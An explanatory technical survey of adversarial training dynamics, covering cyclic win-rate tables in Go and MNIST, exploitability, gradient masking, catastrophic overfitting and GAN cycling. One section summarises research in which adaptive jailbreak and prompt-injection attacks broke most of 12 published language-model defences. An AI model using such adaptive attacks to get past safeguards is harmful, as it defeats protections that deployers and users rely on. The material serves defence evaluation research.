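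*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports a table that passes this test. The paper studies KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. An earlier attack program beat KataGo in 97% of games by exploiting its poor judgement of ring-shaped groups of stones, although amateurs could beat the attack program. (Go researchers call this attack "cyclic" because of the shape of the groups, not because of cycling in training.) Tseng and colleagues trained the defender and the attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved defender.

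With a modest amount of search before each move, each new defender usually beat every earlier attacker. New attackers also did well against earlier defenders. The defenders probably stayed resistant to old attacks because their training data still included games from all previous rounds.

Even so, the final defender was not robust. Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker from a starting point that predated the nine rounds, using less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. The new attacker won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, far more than it needs for superhuman play. It won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096. But the ninth attacker from the original series, which had trained for longer than the others, won 42% of games even when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move.

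The Go table could also mislead, because three of the nine attackers did relatively badly against the defenders they had trained to beat, which made those defenders look unusually robust. The ninth attacker then beat those defenders too, so it is more likely that the three attackers had got stuck in training. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's own report on its automated attacker, has a similar table for language models, in which later attackers do better against nearly every version of the defender.

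### Separating a ranking from a cycle

Large cross-round tables are hard to judge by eye. One way to summarise them is to split the results into a transitive part, which a ranking of the players explains, and a cyclic part, which it does not. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows why the cyclic part is needed, using three Go programs that beat one another in a cycle. A version of AlphaGo that relied on its value network beat a version that relied on its policy network in 70% of games. The policy version beat Zen in 100% of games, and Zen beat the value version in 60%.

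To split such a table, write $\phi(v,w)$ for the win rate of player v against player w, minus one half, so that an even match scores zero. Each player's rating f(v) is its average score against all players, counting a draw against itself. Then

$$\phi(v,w)=\underbrace{f(v)-f(w)}_{\text{transitive}}+\underbrace{c(v,w)}_{\text{cyclic}}.$$

For the three Go programs this gives:

| | Against value version | Against policy version | Against Zen | Rating |
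|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value version | 0 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.033 |
| Policy version | −0.2 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.100 |
| Zen | +0.1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.133 |

The ratings put the policy version first and predict that it will beat the value version by 0.067. It actually loses by 0.2, which leaves a cyclic part of 0.267 in favour of the value version. The same calculation gives the policy version 0.267 over Zen and Zen 0.267 over the value version, so the cyclic parts are equal and form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors.

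Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues prove in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) that every symmetric zero-sum game splits in this way. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proves that the split is unique when all strategies are weighted equally. In a purely transitive game, only the player's own rating matters, so a player that improves against one opponent improves against all of them, which makes it safe to train against the latest opponent. In a purely cyclic game, every gain against some opponents comes with losses against others.

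A defender and an attacker cannot swap roles, so their game is not symmetric. For such cases, the 2018 paper by Balduzzi and colleagues offers a version meant for agents and the tasks they attempt. Applied to a cross-round table, it writes the error of defender i on attack j as

$$S_{ij}=m+a_i+b_j+r_{ij},$$

where m is the average of the whole table, $a_i$ is how far the defender's average error lies from m, and $b_j$ is the same for the attack. The remainder $r_{ij}$ is whatever these averages fail to explain.

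On MNIST at a budget of 0.2, the four pairings of defender and attack from rounds 1 and 2 have errors of 1.1%, 81.6%, 90.4% and 1.0%, which average 43.5%. Each defender's mean error is only 2.2 percentage points from that average, and so is each attack's. The remaining 42.5 points depend on the pairing and account for more than 99% of the variation. It makes little sense to call either classifier more robust overall, because which one has the lower error depends almost entirely on the attack.

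Adding the classifier and the attack from round 80 lowers the remainder's share to 73%. The new classifier's average error is 17.6 points below the table's average, so it is better overall. But attack 80 is also weaker, causing an error rate 17.3 points lower than the average attack does. The split separates these two effects, which a single falling error curve would combine.

These averages depend on which rounds the table includes. If the last 50 rounds produced nearly identical attacks, those attacks would dominate every defender's average. Balduzzi and colleagues (2018) propose weighting the rows and columns by an equilibrium of the game that the table defines. Duplicates then don't change the averages, because the copies share the weight of the original.

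A large remainder can occur even when there is no cycle. Suppose player A always beats B and C, and B always beats C. There is no cycle, and the ratings are +0.333, 0 and −0.333. These ratings predict that A will beat C by 0.667, but a win counts for at most 0.5, so the split gives a "cyclic" part of 0.167 between each pair. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games are often like this, with a clear order among the players but no ratings whose differences reproduce the results. According to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023), some methods can even represent a game without any cycles as a sum of cyclic parts alone.

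It is safer to look for a crossing, where each of two defenders does better than the other on some attack. The classifiers from rounds 1 and 2 cross, so neither is better on every attack. Showing that training is cycling also requires the repeating columns, which a short table may not include. Balduzzi and colleagues point out in the 2019 paper that someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is the stronger move.

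### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

All the attacks in a cross-round table come from the training run itself, so the table cannot reveal an attack that training never found. For that, one has to ask how much the best possible attacker could gain. As before, let f(u,v) be the loss when defender u meets attacker v, and let V be the loss at equilibrium. The defender's exploitability is

$$\max_{v'} f(u,v')-V,$$

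which is the extra loss that a best response can cause compared with equilibrium play. The attacker's exploitability is $V-\min_{u'} f(u',v)$. Adding the two removes V, which is usually unknown, and gives the duality gap:

$$\mathrm{DG}(u,v)=\max_{v'} f(u,v')-\min_{u'} f(u',v).$$

The gap is never negative and is zero at a Nash equilibrium. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, call this sum NashConv and use "exploitability" for its average over the two players.

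In the two-feature game, a classifier that relies on A has a worst-case error of 1, and the best defence against an attacker that corrupts A has an error of 0. The gap is 1, as it is for every other pair of pure strategies. The training error keeps returning to 0, but the gap stays at 1, which correctly shows that training is making no progress. When both players mix their strategies evenly, the gap is ½ − ½ = 0. In the one-feature linear example, where the equilibrium loss is 1, the classifier's exploitability alternates between 0.035 and 0.075.

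The gap is much harder to compute for neural networks. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) describes the exact calculation as NP-hard, since it requires finding the true maximum and minimum of non-convex functions. In practice, researchers train new opponents to approximate the best ones. *A domain agnostic measure for monitoring and evaluating GANs* (2018) does this for generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial data and another is trained to distinguish it from real data. It copies the current opponents and trains the copies for a fixed number of steps while the player being evaluated stays frozen.

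Stopping early makes the estimated gap too small, because an attacker that has not reached its best response causes less than the maximum loss, and a defender that has not reached its own leaves the loss above the minimum. To measure only a defender's robustness, one can skip the second term and report the highest loss that any attacker achieved, but this figure is still a lower bound on the maximum loss.

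Poker shows how far off such a bound can be. Timbers and colleagues compared two ways of finding a best response in a two-player version of the game with restricted betting. One was a shallow search guided by a poker rule of thumb. The other trained a neural network to exploit the fixed opponent and combined it with a deeper search. They tested both on simple strategies whose true gap is known:

| Opponent | True gap (big blinds per game) | Found by shallow search | Found by trained attacker |
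|---|---|---|---|
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 5.69 (65%) | 8.71 (99%) |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 2.31 (99%) | 1.61 (69%) |

The shallow search alone would have missed a third of the random player's weakness. But the trained attacker did worse than the shallow search against the player that always calls, because the search's rule of thumb happened to describe that player exactly. Trying several kinds of attacker and keeping the highest result is therefore best.

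Ordinary matches can be just as misleading. Timbers and colleagues used a standard reinforcement learning method to train an agent at Leduc poker, a small version of poker used in research. The agent lost an average of 0.72 per game to a strong opponent that played close to equilibrium and did not try to exploit this agent in particular. Exact best responses would have beaten it by about 2.4 per game, slightly more than they win from a player that acts at random.

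The same problem affects the MNIST classifiers from round 80. An attack network that Hamm and Mehra trained against them raised their error to between 79% and 100%, depending on the budget. At a budget of 0.2, the attack network raised the error to 100%, compared with 13.1% for a fresh run of FGSM.

Exploitability also leaves out how hard an attack is to find. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program with one losing line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also looking at how much training an attacker needs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the paper behind the original attack on KataGo, reports that training on the attack made the program immune to the original attacker, but that a further 1,155 GPU-days of training restored the attacker's win rate to 47%. The weakness was still there, but exploiting it took more computing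 power per win than it had against the undefended program.

### How recent defences fare against fresh attackers

Defences for language models have mostly faced much weaker tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 of these defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model produce content it should refuse. Others were meant to stop prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. The developers had usually tested their defences on fixed collections of known attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence. Most had reported attack success rates close to zero.

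Nasr and colleagues instead adapted the attack to each defence and gave it plenty of computing power. They used gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and an online competition with more than 500 human participants. The attack success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences.

Three of the defences trained a model on examples of attacks, so they are the closest to Hamm and Mehra's retrained classifiers. Against one of them, Meta SecAlign, the success rate was 2% for a fixed set of attacks and 96% for an adaptive search. A reinforcement learning attacker succeeded in every case tested against the other two, Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Nasr and colleagues compare this to early work on images, where training on weak or precomputed attacks also failed to carry over to new ones. In their view, meaningful robustness has come only from optimising attacks inside the training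 loop, and only against the kinds of attack used there.

A minimax defence protects only against the attacks included in the maximum. DataSentinel, a prompt injection detector, was trained with a minimax objective to withstand adaptive attackers, and its developers reported that it missed almost nothing. The reinforcement learning attacker still got past it in every case, apparently because the developers had searched too small a set of attacks.

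The attacker's knowledge and skill also affected the results. MELON, a defence that runs the model twice to detect injected instructions, let through 76% of attacks from a search that used no information about how the defence worked, and 95% when the search used full information. On a selected set of cases, automated search succeeded in 69% and the human participants succeeded in all of them, though a case counted as a human success if anyone in the group broke it.

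These figures are a poor basis for ranking the 12 defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested them on different benchmarks and with different attacks. They also assumed an attacker with far more time and computing power than most people would use, and they acknowledge that a filter can be useful even if it stops only unsophisticated attacks. The study covers defences published by October 2025. The researchers did not retrain any of them, so the results show how exploitable the defences were at one moment but not whether further rounds of training would have led to progress or to cycling.

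A test of this kind can prove that a defence is broken, but not that it is safe. Nasr and colleagues add that developers should not treat the paper's attacks as a target. A defence trained until those attacks fail would be like the MNIST classifier after round 1, which resisted only the attack it had been trained against.

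## How training on a single-step attack disables the attack instead of the weakness

A defender can lower its loss on FGSM images by becoming robust or by gradient masking. With gradient masking, images that fool the defender still exist, but FGSM no longer produces them, so they don't add to the training loss.

### How a full step can miss

FGSM relies on a linear approximation of the loss around the clean image:

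$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\;\approx\;L(\theta,x,y)+\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)^\top\delta.$$

Under the linear approximation, an FGSM step of size ε raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. But if the loss surface is curved, the loss can rise and then fall before the step ends.

Imagine an image with a single pixel, and let u be the fraction of the budget that the attacker uses, from −1 to 1. Suppose training has produced a classifier with the loss

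$$L(u)=1-\cos\big(2\pi(u+0.1)\big).$$

With two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, the classifier is wrong whenever the loss exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. For positive u, the values are:

| Fraction of budget used | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss predicted by the approximation | 0.19 | 0.93 | 1.67 | 2.41 | 3.15 | 3.88 |
| Actual loss | 0.19 | 1.31 | 2.00 | 1.31 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

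The slope at u = 0 is positive, so FGSM takes the full step to u = 1. The approximation predicts a loss of 3.88 there, but the actual loss is 0.19, the same as for the clean image. At 40% of the budget, the loss is 2 and the classifier misclassifies the image. PGD with steps of a tenth of the budget would reach this point in four steps.

Training minimizes the loss only at u = 1, or at u = 0 and u = 1 if the data includes clean images, so nothing keeps the loss low in between. A classifier with a loss of 0.19 over the entire budget would be robust, but its training loss would be no lower.

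Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, describe these two classifiers as different global minima of the same training problem. At one minimum, no perturbation within the budget causes a high loss. At the other, which they call degenerate, the FGSM image has a low loss and some other image within the budget has a much higher one:

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y)\;\ll\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

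A sufficiently flexible network can reach either.

### Attacked images that are easier than clean ones

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) reported an early sign of a problem in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, after training a network on FGSM images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly but between 86.2% and 88.7% of FGSM images, so the attack was making the images easier to classify.

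This effect is called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the perturbation carries information about that label, which a network can learn to use. Something similar happened in the linear game, where the attack shifted each class in a fixed direction and the retrained classifier used the shift to identify the class.

When Kurakin and his co-authors switched to an attack that did not use the correct label, the effect disappeared. Accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and between 72.0% and 73.4% on attacked ones. They advised against measuring robustness with attacks that use the correct label.

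Leaked labels may not be the whole explanation. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect with an attack that had no access to the correct labels. The paper suggests that, over a range of small budgets, a step along the clean image's gradient lowered the loss. That would be gradient masking, which hiding the label from the attack would not prevent.

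### Showing that the attack had become weaker

Tramèr and colleagues tested an ImageNet network that Kurakin's team had trained with a single-step attack. This attack resembles FGSM but pushes each image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. They wanted to know whether the training had made the network robust or had weakened the attack.

The single-step attack achieved 19% of the multi-step attack's loss on an ordinary network, but only 7% on an adversarially trained network of the same design. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations also fell from 0.13 to 0.02, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's, so a flat loss surface could not explain these changes.

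They then measured the error rates under several attacks, all with a budget of 16/256:

| Attack | Ordinary network | After single-step training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Single step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Single step, computed on a different network | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The trained network resists its own training attack almost completely. But perturbations computed on a different network fooled it more often than perturbations computed from its own gradient, even though its own gradient should give an attacker far better information. The bottom two rows also show that starting with a gradient step works better than starting with a random step on the ordinary network, but worse on the trained network. Near the clean image, the trained network's gradient was therefore less useful to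 an attacker than a random direction.

The single-step images had also become less harmful to other networks. Tramèr and his co-authors found that images computed on the ordinary network caused a 39.2% error rate on a third, undefended network, compared with 31.1% for images computed on the adversarially trained network. Attack 80 in Hamm and Mehra's 80-round experiment showed the same pattern. If the network had only learned to recognise a particular kind of harmful image, those images should still have fooled other networks just as often.

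### The sudden collapse

These tests examined finished networks, so they could not show when the masking began. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that it can begin abruptly. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs (passes through the training images) with a budget of 8/255, then tested them with 50-step PGD from 10 random starting points. With plain FGSM, the network was reasonably robust at first, but within a couple of epochs its accuracy under PGD dropped to zero, a failure they named catastrophic overfitting.

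Whether it happened depended on small details of the training attack:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
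| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

In catastrophic overfitting, the network overfits to the attack rather than simply memorising its training images. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a run that collapsed around epoch 13. Accuracy on FGSM images jumped for both the training and test sets, while test accuracy under 10-step PGD dropped. The overfitting to FGSM therefore carried over to images the network had never seen. The same paper reports a collapse with a single-step version of DeepFool, another attack, so the problem is not specific to FGSM.

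Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the network every 100 batches of plain FGSM training to observe the collapse more closely. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD attack directions fell from 0.82 to 0. Finer measurements showed that this cosine began to fall 200 to 300 batches before the collapse.

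Clean accuracy rises because, once FGSM produces only harmless images, the network is in effect training on clean data. This does nothing to restore its robustness. Pan also found that a weak multi-step attack did not reveal the collapse. Accuracy under PGD with three small steps appeared to rise to 86% while 10-step PGD was defeating the network.

### Collapse without return, and collapse with recovery

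A network that collapses and stays collapsed has settled on a bad solution and is not cycling. The FGSM loss is low there, so training on the attack doesn't push the network away.

Some networks do recover after collapsing. Li, Jana and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, compared two 30-epoch runs of random-start FGSM. When measured once per epoch, one run looked stable, while the other collapsed around epoch 26 and never recovered. Measuring both every 10 batches over the last five epochs showed that the seemingly stable network had also collapsed but regained its robustness within a few batches.

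Li and his co-authors attribute the recovery to the random start, which sometimes lets FGSM find harmful images again. The one-pixel example shows how this could work. FGSM always lands on a harmless point when it starts from the clean image. If it starts at a uniformly random point within the budget, takes a full step and moves any overshoot back to the edge, it lands on a misclassified point about 30% of the time. These misclassified images raise the training loss, and reducing that loss tends to flatten the hidden peak.

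Random starts do not prevent collapse indefinitely. In 25 runs with different random seeds, each planned for 100 epochs, every network collapsed before epoch 70. Li and his co-authors suspect that networks become better at overfitting to the attack as training goes on, especially after the learning rate drops.

To test whether recovery was the key factor, they removed the random start and tracked PGD accuracy on held-out images. Whenever accuracy dropped suddenly, they trained on PGD for a few batches. The network collapsed and recovered several times but stayed robust overall. When they restored the random start, collapses became much rarer. Immediately after a recovery, a network's accuracy was between 38.7% and 41.1% under four attacks, two of which were not PGD. The network had therefore regained real robustness, rather than just learning to mask its gradient from PGD as well.

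There is little evidence that this alternation is a true cycle, though it resembles one. In the experiment without random starts, the recoveries came from a rule that switched the training attack. Pan describes a run with five collapses in 31 epochs, but a rule also kept resetting the weights after a collapse. Only the seemingly stable run recovered through ordinary training. Neither paper tested later networks on attacks made against earlier ones, so it is unclear whether a network that collapses again returns to the same weaknesses or develops new ones.

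### Changing where the step starts

Tramèr and his co-authors had already tried training MNIST networks with a random step before the gradient step. Each pixel first moves by half the budget in a random direction, then by the other half along the gradient's sign. The two moves either add up or cancel, so each pixel ends up at the edge of the budget or at its original value. One network trained this way reached over 90% accuracy on the attack it trained on, but only 18.0% under 20-step PGD.

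Wong and colleagues instead drew the starting point uniformly from the whole budget and took a full step. Over 10 MNIST runs, accuracy against PGD averaged 86.21%, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. The earlier version averaged 34.58%, with a standard deviation of 36 points, so whether a run succeeded depended largely on chance.

For small MNIST networks, they also confirmed robustness with an exact verification method, which doesn't rely on gradients. The network trained with random-start FGSM provably resisted every perturbation up to 0.1 on 96.8% of images, compared with 96.7% for PGD training, so single-step training can reach the good minimum. Their claim that it matches PGD training is less convincing on CIFAR-10. Their own seven-step PGD network was 4.6 points more robust than the best single-step one, though it took 69 minutes to train instead of 12.

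They thought random starts helped because they made the perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM moves pixels only to the edge of the budget, so the network might become robust only there. Consistent with this, PGD's perturbations lay further inside the budget on a collapsed network than on a robust one. A step of 16/255 also fits this explanation, because it is twice the budget and always carries a pixel to the edge, wherever the pixel starts.

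A later experiment, recounted in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022), contradicts it. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a network on PGD perturbations after pushing every pixel to the edge of the budget, and the network did not collapse. Perturbations at the edge are therefore safe to train on if their direction is well chosen. A step of twice the budget may fail because it relies on the linear approximation over a longer distance.

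Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore target the approximation itself. Their method, GradAlign, compares the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at a random point η within the budget and adds a penalty to the training loss when the two point in different directions:

$$\lambda\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big).$$

*SORA* (2026) sets λ to 0.2 when it uses GradAlign as a comparison method. In the one-pixel example, the slope has the wrong sign across half of the budget, so the cosine averages 0 and the penalty averages λ. If the loss were a straight line, the penalty would be 0.

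GradAlign prevented collapse at larger budgets than plain FGSM could handle and narrowed the gap to 10-step PGD training, but it is slow because training has to differentiate a gradient. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, simplified it by aligning the network's outputs instead of its gradients, which halved the training time and gave better results. They then found that they could drop the alignment and just add noise to the images.

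De Jorge and colleagues proposed N-FGSM in the same year. It also adds noise to the image before the gradient step, but the noise is stronger than in earlier methods, and the combined perturbation may exceed the budget. This adds almost no computation. According to *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024), however, N-FGSM still collapses when the budget is large enough.

Two recent benchmarks on CIFAR-10 compare these remedies. The first three columns of results show accuracies from Xu and colleagues, and the last shows accuracies with standard deviations from Pan.

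| Training method | FGSM | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 62.00% | 45.96% | 42.80% | 43.09% ± 5.33 |
| GradAlign | 60.56% | 47.63% | 43.92% | 47.99% ± 0.62 |
| N-FGSM | 60.93% | 48.51% | 44.54% | 47.77% ± 0.41 |

None of these networks is masked the way a collapsed one is, yet each scores at least 12 points higher against FGSM than against PGD, so a gap of this size doesn't prove a collapse. GradAlign and N-FGSM score within a point of each other in both benchmarks, but their scores differ by more than three points between benchmarks, so the rest of the training recipe matters more than the choice between the two methods.

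In the second benchmark, ordinary PGD training scored 44.33%, lower than either of them. With a running average of the network's weights, it scored 50.49%. The benchmark also keeps such an average for single-step methods, so the higher figure is probably the fairer comparison.

### Borrowing attacks from other networks

Tramèr and his co-authors reduced the defender's influence over the attack with ensemble adversarial training, which computes some of the perturbations on other networks that were trained beforehand and kept fixed. For each batch, they randomly chose either the current defender or one of the fixed networks to compute the perturbations. The defender could not change the fixed networks' gradients, so it could lower its loss on their perturbations only by classifying the perturbed images correctly.

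These are the error rates of four ImageNet networks of the same design. The last column gives the highest error rate across 20 attacks computed on networks that were not used in the training.

| Training | Clean images | Its own single-step attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Single-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Ensemble, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
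| Ensemble, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

Training on attacks computed on other, fixed networks made the defender clearly more resistant to transferred attacks. Adding a third fixed network improved that resistance by only 0.6 points and made the defender much weaker against single-step attacks computed on the defender itself, which then appeared less often in training. Tramèr and his co-authors conclude that the benefit comes mainly from separating the attack from the defender and only slightly from using more varied attacks.

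Ensemble training also reduced gradient masking. A single step achieved 13% to 18% of the loss from a multi-step attack, compared with 7% after ordinary single-step training. But the networks remained about as vulnerable as before to multi-step and random-start attacks that used their own gradients. The method therefore protected mainly against attackers who could not see the defender's parameters.

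Even that protection weakened as attacks improved. A larger ensemble-trained network ranked first of 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, averaging 95.3% accuracy on attacked images. The organisers had chosen easy images, and the network classified 97.9% of them correctly without an attack. Tramèr and his co-authors then released the network, so attackers could target it directly. In the final round, the entry with the best worst-case result randomly changed each image before passing it to this network. That entry kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every submitted attack, while the overall winner, which used a different technique, fell to 11.8% against some attacks.

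Tramèr and colleagues also cite a 2018 study in which ensemble training resisted perturbations from a trained generator network on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But they acknowledged in a later revision of their abstract that more elaborate transferred attacks had since substantially reduced their models' accuracy. A fixed set of networks has the same weakness as a stored set of attacks, because it represents only the attackers that existed when training began.

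### What starts the collapse

The degenerate minimum explains why a masked network can stay masked, but not why a network suddenly becomes masked after many robust epochs. Several papers have looked for the trigger in what the network learns. The 2022 paper on non-robust features induced collapses by adding features to the training images that help identify the class but are easy to attack. A network can use these features to gain clean accuracy if it disables FGSM, but it has to ignore them to be robust.

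*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network had almost entirely lost the features that several classes share, which it had learned earlier in training. The paper calls this forgetting an underlying mechanism of the collapse. It could just as well be a result of the collapse, because robust features are less useful to a network that is effectively training on clean images.

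Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network predict a particular class. They argue that the FGSM perturbation becomes a weak backdoor trigger, with recognisable patterns for different classes. This is close to label leaking. They propose repairs from backdoor research, such as fine-tuning the network, reinitialising part of it or penalising unusually large weights.

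Pan offers a different explanation: the weights drift towards the collapsed state because the training loss hardly changes along the way, not because that state is a better solution. He tested points on a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the network's current weights, recomputing the attack at each point. On the paths that ended at a collapsed network, accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level and was no lower at the collapsed end.

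The measurements do not fully establish this. The runs used label smoothing, which lowers the target for the correct class from 1 to about 0.6. Even a perfect fit then has a loss of around 1.5, while guessing evenly among ten classes gives 2.3, so a 7.5% change in loss covers more than 7.5% of the range between them. The paths also start from averaged weights, which often fit better than the current ones, so they do not show whether the loss fell as the network itself collapsed. Pan concedes that under plain FGSM the drift has a consistent direction and eventually moves the averaged weights too. Random wandering would not do that, so something in the training must favour the masked state.

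Pan therefore resets the weights to their running average when PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. He applied this to a single-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Two of four runs collapsed without resets, and none of four collapsed with them. Accuracy under AutoAttack with resets averaged 50.45%, about the same as for PGD training with averaged weights. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. Resetting did not rescue plain FGSM, which reached only 38.34% because its averaged weights were deteriorating as well.

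### Whether more steps are enough

Multi-step training has collapsed far less often. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) trained CIFAR-10 networks for 200 epochs. Under FGSM training, the network's outputs on FGSM and PGD images diverged rapidly around epochs 30 and 180, but under seven-step PGD training they stayed close throughout. *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021) found that even two steps prevented the collapse in its runs. Multi-step training does suffer from robust overfitting, a separate problem in which accuracy under attack on test images declines gradually rather than suddenly.

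A small amount of PGD training can also improve robustness. Li and colleagues turned their repair rule into a training method that checks the network every 20 batches and switches to PGD if its accuracy has fallen by more than 10 points. This raised accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 from 46.14% to 48.43%. When they also used a smaller budget before epoch 70 and only PGD from then on, accuracy reached 53.09%. Full PGD training reached 51.74% and took about four times as long.

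Masking can also defeat a multi-step attack. If the attacker in the one-pixel example takes two steps of half the budget each, the first leads to u = 0.5, just past the peak. The slope there is negative, so the second step leads back to the clean image. Smaller steps would stop at the peak, and random starts would make it even less likely that every attempt fails.

Gradient masking in real networks can also weaken attacks that take many steps. Pan's two collapsed networks kept about 25% accuracy under 50-step PGD but only 7.5% under AutoAttack. Both were trained on a single-step attack, so they do not show that PGD training has the same effect. The runs without a collapse do not rule out that possibility, particularly for larger perturbation budgets, where even a multi-step attack has to take longer steps or more of them.

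## Why two networks trained by gradient steps can circle each other

A learned attacker, like the defender, changes its parameters a little at each step. In the linear game, small defender steps were enough to stop the cycling, but the attacker always played its exact best response. When both sides take small gradient steps, they can circle an equilibrium without ever reaching it.

Most of the theory comes from research on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces artificial data and a discriminator learns to tell it from real data. In the original version, one network minimises a loss that the other maximises, so the game has the same form as the one between a defender and a learned attacker.

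### The smallest game that circles

The standard example is

$$f(x,y)=xy,$$

where the defender chooses the number x to make f small and the attacker chooses y to make it large. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. This is the two-feature game in other coordinates. If the classifier relies on A with probability p = ½ + x and the attacker corrupts A with probability q = ½ + y, the expected error is ½ + 2xy. The one real difference is that x and y can now take any value.

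Each player's gradient depends only on the other player's number. The defender moves x in the direction −y, and the attacker moves y in the direction +x. Suppose both start positive. The defender lowers x, but y keeps growing while x is above zero. When x reaches zero, its equilibrium value, y is at its peak and pushes x into negative numbers. Then y starts to fall, and it also overshoots zero, because x is at its most negative when y gets there.

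*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) describes the same overshoot in probably the simplest possible GAN. All the real data sit at zero, the generator outputs a single number, and the discriminator is a straight line through zero with an adjustable slope. The slope is steepest when the generator's output reaches zero, so the output moves past it.

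If the players move continuously, then $dx/dt=-y$ and $dy/dt=x$, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}(x^2+y^2)=2x(-y)+2y(x)=0.$$

The distance from the equilibrium never changes, and the path is a circle.

Real training takes steps of some size η. If both players compute their gradients first and then move at the same time, the new values are x − ηy and y + ηx, and

$$(x-\eta y)^2+(y+\eta x)^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

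The distance therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ per step. At η = 0.1 this is only half a percent per step, but over 100 steps the distance grows by a factor of 1.64. It grows because the gradient points along the tangent to the circle, and a straight step along a tangent always ends outside the circle. Smaller steps slow the drift but can't reverse it. One full turn multiplies the distance by about $e^{\pi\eta}$, which is 1.37 at η = 0.1 and 1.03 at η = 0.01.

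The players can also take turns, which is common when training networks. The defender moves first, to $x'=x-\eta y$, and the attacker responds to the new value with $y'=y+\eta x'$. Now the quantity $x^2+y^2-\eta xy$ stays the same. To check this, note that $y'-\eta x'=y$ and $x'+\eta y=x$, so

$$x'^2+y'(y'-\eta x')=x'^2+y\,y'=x'(x'+\eta y)+y^2=x\,x'+y^2=x^2-\eta xy+y^2.$$

For η below 2, this quantity is constant along an ellipse around the equilibrium. The path stays on that ellipse, so it neither diverges nor converges. At η = 0.1 the ellipse is almost a circle, and the distance from the equilibrium varies by only about 5%. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) proves a general version for players with many parameters and different step sizes, again if the steps are not too large.

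Giving the attacker extra steps per turn does not stop the circling here. Mescheder et al. show that, with $n_1$ steps for one player and $n_2$ for the other, the game behaves as if both had taken single steps of size $\eta\sqrt{n_1n_2}$. The path still circles, or diverges if that step size exceeds 2.

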